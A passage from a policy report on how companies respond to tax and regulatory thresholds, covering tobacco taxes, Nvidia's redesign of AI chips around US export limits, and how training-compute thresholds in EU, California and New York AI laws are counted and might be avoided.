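Sales of roll-your-own tobacco fell by 74% under the tax, but combined sales of roll-your-own and pipe tobacco rose by more than half. People in the industry did not attribute the increase to more pipe smoking. Some shops had machines that turned pipe tobacco into a carton of 200 cigarettes in under ten minutes. GAO's staff made a carton in Maryland for about $25, roughly half the price of a carton of discount cigarettes nearby. These figures do not measure illness or total smoking, but they rule out the possibility that most people who rolled their own cigarettes had quit.

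The Treasury responded by requiring the words "pipe tobacco" wherever the brand name appeared on the packet, but the shift continued. It also asked for comments on possible physical standards, such as moisture or the width of the cut. Companies disagreed about which standard to use, and some pointed out that a smoker could grind wide-cut tobacco more finely at home.

The pattern has lasted. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025) reports that roll-your-own fell from 78% of the combined market for loose tobacco in 2008 to 5% in fiscal year 2024, when large cigars made up about 98% of all cigars. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019) put the revenue lost to both shifts between April 2009 and September 2018 at $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion, after allowing for people who would have bought less at the higher rates. GAO has recommended since 2012 that Congress consider equalising the taxes on roll-your-own and pipe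 tobacco, but Congress had not closed either tax gap by July 2025. GAO estimates that raising the pipe tobacco rate to the roll-your-own rate would bring in at least $1.5 billion more over five years.

### When companies change the product itself

A company looking for the cheapest way across a threshold is more likely to make a real change if the taxed quantity is easy to verify, since faking it then risks a penalty, and if the quantity is close to the harm, since an honest reduction then does some good. A levy needs a quantity that meets both conditions. The weight of a cigar is very easy to verify, but adding a fraction of a gram does not make the cigar any less harmful. Research spending is much closer to what the Chinese government wanted, but an auditor cannot easily tell whether an engineer spent the afternoon on research.

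Sugar content is easy to verify because an inspector can buy a can in any shop and have a laboratory test it. The exceptions are cases where the tax depends on something the laboratory can't measure, such as the dilution ratio for squash or whether lactose was added. Added lactose is chemically identical to the lactose in milk, so HMRC will need the company's records. Car emissions are harder to verify because they vary with the driver, the weather and the tyres, and the rating comes from a test that the maker can prepare for. Checking the rating against real driving takes data from many drivers.

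The sugar levy has less of an advantage over the car taxes in how closely its measure tracks harm. A gram of CO2 does the same damage wherever a car emits it, while a gram of sugar harms some people more than others. If governments could measure emissions on the road cheaply, grams per kilometre would probably be at least as good a measure as grams per 100 ml. Neither accounts for how much people drive or drink. The main weakness of the car taxes is that they use test results instead of road emissions, whereas an accurate label gives the amount of sugar in the drink people consume.

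Larger rewards make verification more important. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a 6% threshold, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share of R&D by almost 10 percentage points, though real research also increased. They argue, in line with Slemrod's point about disputes, that a notch leaves the authorities fewer companies to check than an ordinary tax credit would. A notch may therefore produce more real research than a tax credit for the same lost revenue if relabelling is easy, but the credit does better if relabelling is hard.

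A levy on training compute would probably have verification problems more like the Chinese programme's than the drinks levy's. The compute figure would come largely from the developer's own records, and an inspector could not measure it in the finished model the way a laboratory measures sugar in a can.

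## A case from computing: AI chips redesigned to fit US export limits

Computing power is easier to verify in a chip than in a finished AI model, because anyone who has the chip can test how fast it runs. Since October 2022 the United States has used published limits on chip specifications to restrict sales of fast AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, responded by making versions for China that stayed within the limits. The government then changed the limits, and Nvidia changed its chips again. At first the government banned sales above the limits instead of taxing them, but in January 2026 it also introduced a tariff defined by chip performance.

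### A chip had to reach both limits

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached two limits at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the rule and said it would refuse most applications.

One limit was on processing speed, measured as the number of operations a chip performed per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip reached the limit of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

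The other limit, 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep sharing intermediate results.

Nvidia's A100 just reached both limits. The rule covered only chips that reached both, so Nvidia had to lower just one specification. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with a slower link to other chips and the same processing speed. In early 2023 it made the same change to its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

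| | Processing speed × bit length | Link to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 limit | 4,800 | 600 GB/s | none |
| A100 (unrestricted version) | 4,990 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 (for China) | 4,990 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 (unrestricted version) | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 (for China) | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |

The limits come from the rule. The chip figures are rounded from widely reported specifications, which are less well documented for the Chinese versions than for the originals.

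Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between chips, which its customers would miss less than processing speed, much as Japanese carmakers added weight when that was cheaper than saving fuel. Slower links delay training only when chips have to wait for data, and programmers can avoid some of the delay by having the chips calculate in the meantime. The H800 therefore remained a very good training chip, with three times the processing speed of the A100, which the rule kept out of China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

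### The 2023 revision

BIS announced new limits on 17 October 2023. The new rules dropped the limit on the link between chips, which Nvidia had designed its chips for China around, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI" with military uses, Export Compliance Daily reported.

The revised rule kept the processing measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For chips meant for data centres, the two combine as follows:

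| TPP | Restricted if performance density is |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | anything |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | never |

Some of these chips needed a licence, and others only advance notice to the government.

The density limit is meant to stop companies from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a large one, according to a law firm's summary, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Suppose a company splits the H100, which has a TPP of 15,800, into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 3,950, which is below 4,800, but the rule still restricts it because its density is about 19, the same as the H100's. To escape the rule, the company would have to split the H100 into ten chips with a TPP of 1,580 each. Connecting ten chips costs more and wastes more time than connecting four,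 so the density limit makes splitting less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, fitted just inside the new limits. Its TPP was about 2,370, just under the 2,400 tier, and its density was 2.9, below the 3.2 limit for the tier beneath. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the AI processing power disabled. This was wasteful, but a small, efficient chip with the same TPP would have exceeded the density limit.

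The RTX 4090D relied on a different part of the rule. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, and according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), another law firm summary, chips not designed or marketed for data centres were restricted only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. Nvidia cut the card's TPP by about 11%, which took it below that threshold, and began selling the new version in China at the end of December 2023. Its performance density would have been far above the limit for a data-centre chip.

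| | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 (for China) | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Limit for the H20 | 2,400 | 3.2 | none | none |
| RTX 4090 | 5,290 | 8.7 | no dedicated link | 1,010 GB/s |
| RTX 4090D (for China) | 4,710 | 7.7 | no dedicated link | 1,010 GB/s |
| Limit for the RTX 4090D | 4,800 | none | none | none |

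The H20's link speed is the best evidence that Nvidia was responding to the rules and not to Chinese customers' tastes. Nvidia had cut link speed to 400 GB/s when the rule limited it. Once BIS dropped that limit, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s and cut processing performance instead.

### Memory bandwidth

The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing performance but could read its memory faster than the H100. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 limits covered memory speed. The 2022 rule explicitly excluded transfers to "volatile memories", the kind that hold a model while it runs.

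Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is answering. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory. The H100, with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s, can read a 70-gigabyte model at most 48 times a second, and the H20, with 4,000 GB/s, at most 57 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore write up to about a fifth faster than the H100, despite having less than a sixth of its processing performance. Processing speed becomes more important when a chip serves many users at once, because it can use each reading of the model for all of them. It is also usually more important than bandwidth in training. The redesign that satisfied the 2023 rule therefore made the chip much worse for training but better at answering for some uses.

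This gap mattered more as developers began to use more computation to generate answers. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Three months later, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Few sales followed, partly because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip.

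### The H200 and the 2026 licensing rule

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with faster and larger memory, and of AMD's competing MI325X. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Chips above either limit still face a presumption of refusal. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is about right for processing power, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only a fifth higher.

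The 2026 rule is much harder to meet with a specially designed chip than the earlier rules were. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and the exporter has to explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch. The total performance of a model's exports to China cannot exceed half the total that its maker has shipped to American customers, which rules out any model sold only in China. An independent American laboratory also has to test a sample from every shipment, so BIS no longer relies on the maker's stated specifications.

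### A tariff defined by performance

President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on some of the same chips from 15 January 2026 in a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). A customs bulletin from the Cargo Systems Messaging Service lists two pairs of ranges, each with one range for TPP and one for memory bandwidth. The tariff applies to a chip only if it falls within both ranges of the same pair.

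| TPP | Memory bandwidth | Chip in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Over 14,000 and under 17,500 | Over 4,500 and under 5,000 GB/s | Nvidia H200 |
| Over 20,800 and under 21,100 | Over 5,800 and under 6,200 GB/s | AMD MI325X |

These ranges are so narrow that they almost single out individual products. The fact sheet that accompanied the tariff names the two chips, according to the law firm summary *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (Cassidy Levy Kent). *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, which would put it just outside its range. That figure seems to be rounded, and AMD's own speed figure gives a TPP of about 20,900, which is inside the range.

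The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, so it mainly affects chips bound for China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the licensing rule requires tests in the United States, so Nvidia has to import the chips before it can export them. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out.

Each range has an upper and a lower limit, so in principle a maker could avoid the tariff by improving its chip. An H200 with memory bandwidth of 5,000 GB/s instead of 4,800 would be exempt from the tariff. But it would be a new product and would not qualify for the more lenient licence review, so the licensing rule discourages makers from redesigning chips to avoid the tariff.

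The tariff does less to stop buyers from switching to another chip. The original H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s is below the taxed range. By these figures, it could qualify for the same licence review without being subject to the tariff, so a Chinese buyer could avoid the 25% charge by accepting slower and smaller memory.

Sales figures cannot show whether any buyers did this. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper family, which includes both chips, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. It did not say how much of this was the H200 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

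The US and Chinese governments also affected sales more than the tariff did. In July an American official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let in the first deliveries in August, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission. That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but did not explain why.

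### Counting chips together

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

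Companies could stay below a threshold on total capacity by splitting it between data centres, so the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning those that share computing resources or workloads (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a Chinese company rents 700 H200s in each of two data centres, whether it crosses the threshold seems to depend on whether the data centres are linked. The British government dealt with a similar problem when it proposed to treat connected drinks companies as one. It is probably harder to check whether two data centres share a workload than whether two companies share an owner.

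### How far the case applies to a levy

Each chip made for China has an unrestricted version to compare it with, so researchers do not need to estimate a counterfactual distribution. The case shows that a large company will quickly design products around a published computing threshold. The A800 appeared about a month after the first rule, although Nvidia had earlier notice from a government letter in August 2022. The RTX 4090D took about ten weeks. Nvidia could move this fast because it was disabling parts of existing designs, not creating new ones. BIS took a year to close the gap that the A800 had used.

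Judging by their specifications, the A800 and H800 kept nearly all of the capabilities that worried the US government, while the H20 lost most of its value for training. But specifications cannot show whether the rules achieved their purpose of reducing what the Chinese military gained from AI.

A ban gives a company a much stronger reason to redesign a product than most taxes would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 and makes a profit of $20,000 on it. If the chip were banned, Nvidia could still make $10,000 by selling a slower version for $20,000 at the same production cost. If the chip instead faced a 25% tariff, Nvidia would owe $7,500 and make $12,500 even if it absorbed the whole charge, so it would keep selling the original. The speed and scale of Nvidia's response to the export limits are therefore a poor guide to what a moderate levy would do.

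Each of the few companies that sell AI chips to China can also spread the cost of one redesign over a very large number of chips. An AI developer might have only one or two training runs near a threshold in a year, so each run would have to save enough tax to pay for much of the redesign. But a developer that splits a run or changes its method does not have to persuade customers to buy a visibly slower product, as long as the finished model works just as well.

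## Existing compute thresholds in law, and whether models cluster below them

Some laws in Europe and the United States impose duties on developers when training compute passes a threshold. These duties are the closest thing to a levy on training runs, and they give a developer close to a threshold some reason to stay below it.

### The thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan,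 2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the duties for the largest models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

The EU threshold is less rigid than the 5 g line for soft drinks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer above it can argue that its model is not as capable as the most advanced ones, though the duties apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ therefore can't be sure of escaping the duties, so it has less reason to stop there.

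California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators aimed the law at catastrophes, such as a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework for assessing these risks, according to a summary on the bill tracker BillTrack50.

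New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also sets a threshold of 10²⁶, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

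| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Public reports and incident reports, plus a safety framework for developers with revenue over $500 million | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
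| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Safety plan and incident reports | No list of stages |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government, including safety test results | Not specified |

### One model, three totals

The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In general, a developer should count all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the computation for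 all 100. If it builds on an earlier model's weights (the numbers set by training) or merges several models, it should also count the computation used to train those models.

The guidelines exclude compute spent on safety testing, failed experiments and generating synthetic data that anyone can download. They also exclude compute spent training the teacher model used in distillation and training reward models, which score another model's answers as it learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

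California's list of what counts toward the compute total is shorter. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm summary, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The list doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models.

Suppose a developer trains a model partly on text that a larger model generated for that purpose. The table uses invented figures in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP appears as 10.

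| Stage | Compute used | Pre-training only | California's list | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Generating private synthetic text | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Training the reward model | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the larger model | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 7 | 9 | 10.5 |

The model is below 10²⁶ on the first two counts and above it on the third. All three totals are far above the EU's actual threshold of 10²⁵, but a model trained with one-tenth the computation would fall on either side of that threshold in the same way. The proportions are realistic. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, and Google DeepMind report that generating synthetic data for the phi-4 model took about a quarter as much computation as its pre-training. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's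 R1-Zero took about a fifth as much as the pre-training of its base model.

The developer could also publish the synthetic text. The EU total would then fall to 9, below the threshold, with no change to the model. This is similar to the squash maker printing a new dilution ratio, except that the developer has to give its data to competitors.

None of the totals include the larger model's 20 units. New York's 2025 text dealt with this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computation cost more than $5 million, regardless of its own total.

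It is unclear whether a company in the EU can use the exclusion for teacher models to lower the compute counted for its own models. The European Commission says that everything a provider develops from a large pre-training run is the same model, and it names distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the original model's compute counts, so a distilled version of a general-purpose model is itself a general-purpose model. But the exclusion has no exception for a company's own teacher model. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question authoritatively.

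### Who does the work, and how they measure it

EU treatment also depends on which company does the training. The Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as the new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company B fine-tunes it with another 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ would put A over the threshold if A had done all the training itself. But B used only 31% of the original amount, so neither company crosses it.

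Hiring B to do the fine-tuning would not help A, because work done on A's behalf counts as A's. That rule works only if officials find out who is working for whom.

Measurement adds further uncertainty because the guidelines allow two methods. For most language models, a developer can multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens it trained on, and then by 6. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. Alternatively, the developer can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If the same training run kept 5,000 H100 chips busy for 74 days at 40% of their maximum speed, the total is about 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

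A gap of this size is typical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The chip method also counts computation that the other formula leaves out. The study recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which in this example is 1.07 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The European Commission instead lets developers choose either method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵.

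Developers increasingly train with less precise numbers, which takes less time on the same chip but doesn't reduce the compute total in the EU. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, while the American chip rules give it half the weight.

### Proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, looked for ways to make a more capable model without crossing the thresholds in the executive order and the AI Act. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, which closed some of these loopholes.

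The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its 10²⁶ threshold, so a developer could have trained a model to just below that level, then continued training it and called the extra work fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, because people have adapted tens of thousands of models and most adaptations use less than 1% of the original computation. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

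The 15% comes from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to the compute used to train it. The error varied by about 1% by chance in the underlying data, so the figure is based on the extra compute needed to reduce the error by 2%. If the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, that reduction requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%, which is rounded up to 15%.

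The rule would create a notch of its own. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tunes it with another 14.9% of that amount, the fine-tuning isn't counted and the total stays at 9 × 10²⁵. At 15.1%, the fine-tuning is counted and the total jumps to 1.04 × 10²⁶, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold.

The 15% is also based on the gains from ordinary pre-training, and some kinds of fine-tuning improve a model much more per operation. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind give the example of OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason at length before answering. They think it was probably based on GPT-4o, and that the extra training took less than 10% of the original pre-training compute. It scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, though part of that gain came from thinking longer when in use. If they are right about the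 10%, the proposed rule would not have covered the training that made o1 different.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to deal with distillation. One is to cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU, because they estimate that distillation can save up to 90% of the computation. Under the second proposal, whether a model is covered could depend on how the law defines distillation. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be covered if it was distilled but exempt if it had learned only from human writing, and many models learn from both human writing and the output of other models.

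Another technique is model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. This can take 20% to 76% less computation than training from scratch. The Commission's guidelines now count the computation used to train the original weights, so a developer can no longer leave it out of the total. However, they do not adjust for the saving, so an expanded model can still be more capable than a model trained from scratch with the same total.

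Their last proposed fix is to count unusually heavy computation at the time of use, which none of these laws does. If a developer increased the computation per answer by a factor of 100 to 1,000, regulators would treat the model as if its training had used about 100 times as much computation. This would be difficult to administer because developers and their customers can change the computation per answer after a model's release, so a model could cross the threshold because a customer selected a slower setting.

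Erben and colleagues prefer a general rule to a separate fix for each technique. They would count every computation that directly updates the final model or generates training data specific to that model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while learning from that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

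This rule still leaves difficult cases. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that developers could reuse for other models, whereas the Commission counts it unless the data is public. Their rule could remove the 1.5 units that put the model in the earlier example above 10²⁶. They would also let developers skip detailed records for techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for those records. As with the 15% rule, o1's reasoning training would probably fit within that allowance.

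### The dispute over training compute as a proxy

Training compute is useful to a regulator only if it helps predict what a model can do. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that it does this less well than it used to. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, and models with more of it were usually more capable. Developers now get large gains from other stages, and an operation used for reasoning training can add much more capability than one used for pre-training, so adding them together gives a misleading total.

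A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. A model that can search the web and run its own code can do more than the same model without those tools, but its training compute is identical, so a better rule for counting that compute would not capture the difference.

They would still keep compute thresholds. A developer has to plan a large training run in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most advanced capabilities will probably keep coming from the developers that use the most computation. They suggest using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, alongside direct tests of what the models can do. They also raise the possibility of regulating whole organisations, which would avoid having to work out which computation belongs to which model.

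This is close to the defence in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It presents the threshold as a first filter, after which regulators test the models above it and restrict only those found to be dangerous. Without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests, which large companies could afford more easily than start-ups. Other filters, such as the number of users, can be applied only after release. As a fallback, the article suggests also covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, as some drafts of SB 1047 did.

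The defence is convincing for a filter, because the second stage can clear a harmless model that the first stage selects. But it can't catch a dangerous model below the threshold, since nobody tests it. The EU can use its power of designation in such cases, and California's legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that models behind the frontier may need further legislation, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) records. A levy would rely much more heavily on compute as a proxy for risk. If the tax depended only on the operation count, developers would owe it on harmless models above the threshold but not on dangerous ones below it. Adding a capability test would help, but the tax would lose much of the simplicity that makes a threshold attractive.

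There is also disagreement about where the threshold should be. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have also pushed for a higher figure, to reduce the burden on local companies. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although dozens more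 models were about to exceed the threshold.

This uncertainty affects developers' incentive to stay below the threshold. For example, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has less reason to cut it to 9 × 10²⁴ if it expects the threshold to rise tenfold.

### Looking for a cluster

Epoch AI publishes a database of large AI models with estimates of their training compute. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models in it above 10²⁵ FLOP and none above 10²⁶. The executive order was in force at the time, so the absence of models above 10²⁶ could look like the gap that theory predicts above a notch.

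But a notch should leave products on both sides of the gap, as the drinks levy did with full-sugar cola. Here, nobody was yet known to have completed a run further above the line either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with published training details, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch later estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had used more than 4 × 10²⁶. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced on 3 January 2025 that its pre-training was complete, more than two weeks before Trump revoked the order. At least one developer therefore went far past the line while it was in force, which is not very surprising, since the order only required reports.

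The growing number of models above 10²⁵ also shows that the largest developers are not avoiding the EU threshold. They would gain little by keeping one model below it when their other models are above it, because the European Commission allows them to develop some safety measures once and apply them to all their models. A developer whose largest model is close to 10²⁵ has more to gain, since staying below the threshold could spare it all of the duties. Any bunching is most likely among these smaller developers, but there are few of them, and a few models just below 10²⁵ could easily be there by chance.

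The estimates are also too imprecise to reveal clustering. Even Epoch's "confident" estimates can be off by a factor of about three. If ten developers had all deliberately stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Epoch's estimates for them might run from 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵. Nearly half would appear to be above the threshold, and the chart would show no spike. Errors this large would have made the British sugar data useless, because a drink with 4.9 g of sugar could have appeared anywhere from about 1.6 g to 14.7 g.

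The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 do not publish the number of operations used in training or the size of the model, so researchers have to estimate training compute from indirect evidence such as prices, speed and benchmark scores. These estimates would not show whether a developer had chosen to stop just short of a threshold.

Epoch also counts compute slightly differently from EU law. It includes pre-training and post-training but leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. In the invented example, Epoch would record 9 units, while the total under the EU guidelines would be 10.5. A model that appears just below the threshold in the database may therefore be above it under EU law.

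Official records may not show whether models cluster below the threshold, because developers have to notify the Commission only about models that reach it. The list of cars subject to the Gas Guzzler Tax also left out untaxed cars, but official test results covered those. No public agency measures every AI model.

### What developers have said

A developer's statements could reveal its intentions even when compute estimates are poor. The best-known example is what Anthropic said about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had told him the model would not be considered a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a price of about $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests the model used a few times 10²⁵ FLOP.

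The statement places the model below 10²⁶, but it is not evidence that Anthropic was avoiding a threshold. Trump had revoked the executive order a month earlier, and California did not enact SB 53 until September. If the cost-based estimate is right, the model was also above the EU threshold, the only one of the three that was already law. Anthropic was answering a question about the model's size and did not explain why it chose that size. According to Mollick, the company expected its future models to be much larger.

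OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a shift toward reasoning training, though a smaller total is also what one would expect if companies were trying to stay below thresholds. OpenAI had found that reasoning training gave larger gains than more pre-training. Doing enough of it on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute than the company could spare, so it used a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

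Epoch had no access to OpenAI's internal plans, so its account is an informed guess, but the timing supports it. No American threshold of 10²⁶ was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and both models were probably well above 10²⁵. Smaller models also cost less to run and answer faster, which matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users. Because developers have good commercial reasons to choose smaller runs, a small run near a threshold is weak evidence of the law's influence.

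A change in the EU threshold would provide a better test. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, researchers could check whether developers that had stayed just below 10²⁵ moved up, and whether new models clustered just below 10²⁶. Chip costs or training methods would be unlikely to cause both changes at that moment. Researchers would still need developers to supply more precise compute figures than Epoch can estimate from outside.

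## Experiments on what can replace training compute

A developer that keeps a training run below a threshold gets a weaker model unless it can make up for the missing compute. It might split the work into several runs, train on the output of a stronger model, or let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. Machine learning researchers have tested all three methods, usually to save money or to cope with a shortage of text. Most of their experiments used models far too small to approach any threshold.

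### Many smaller runs

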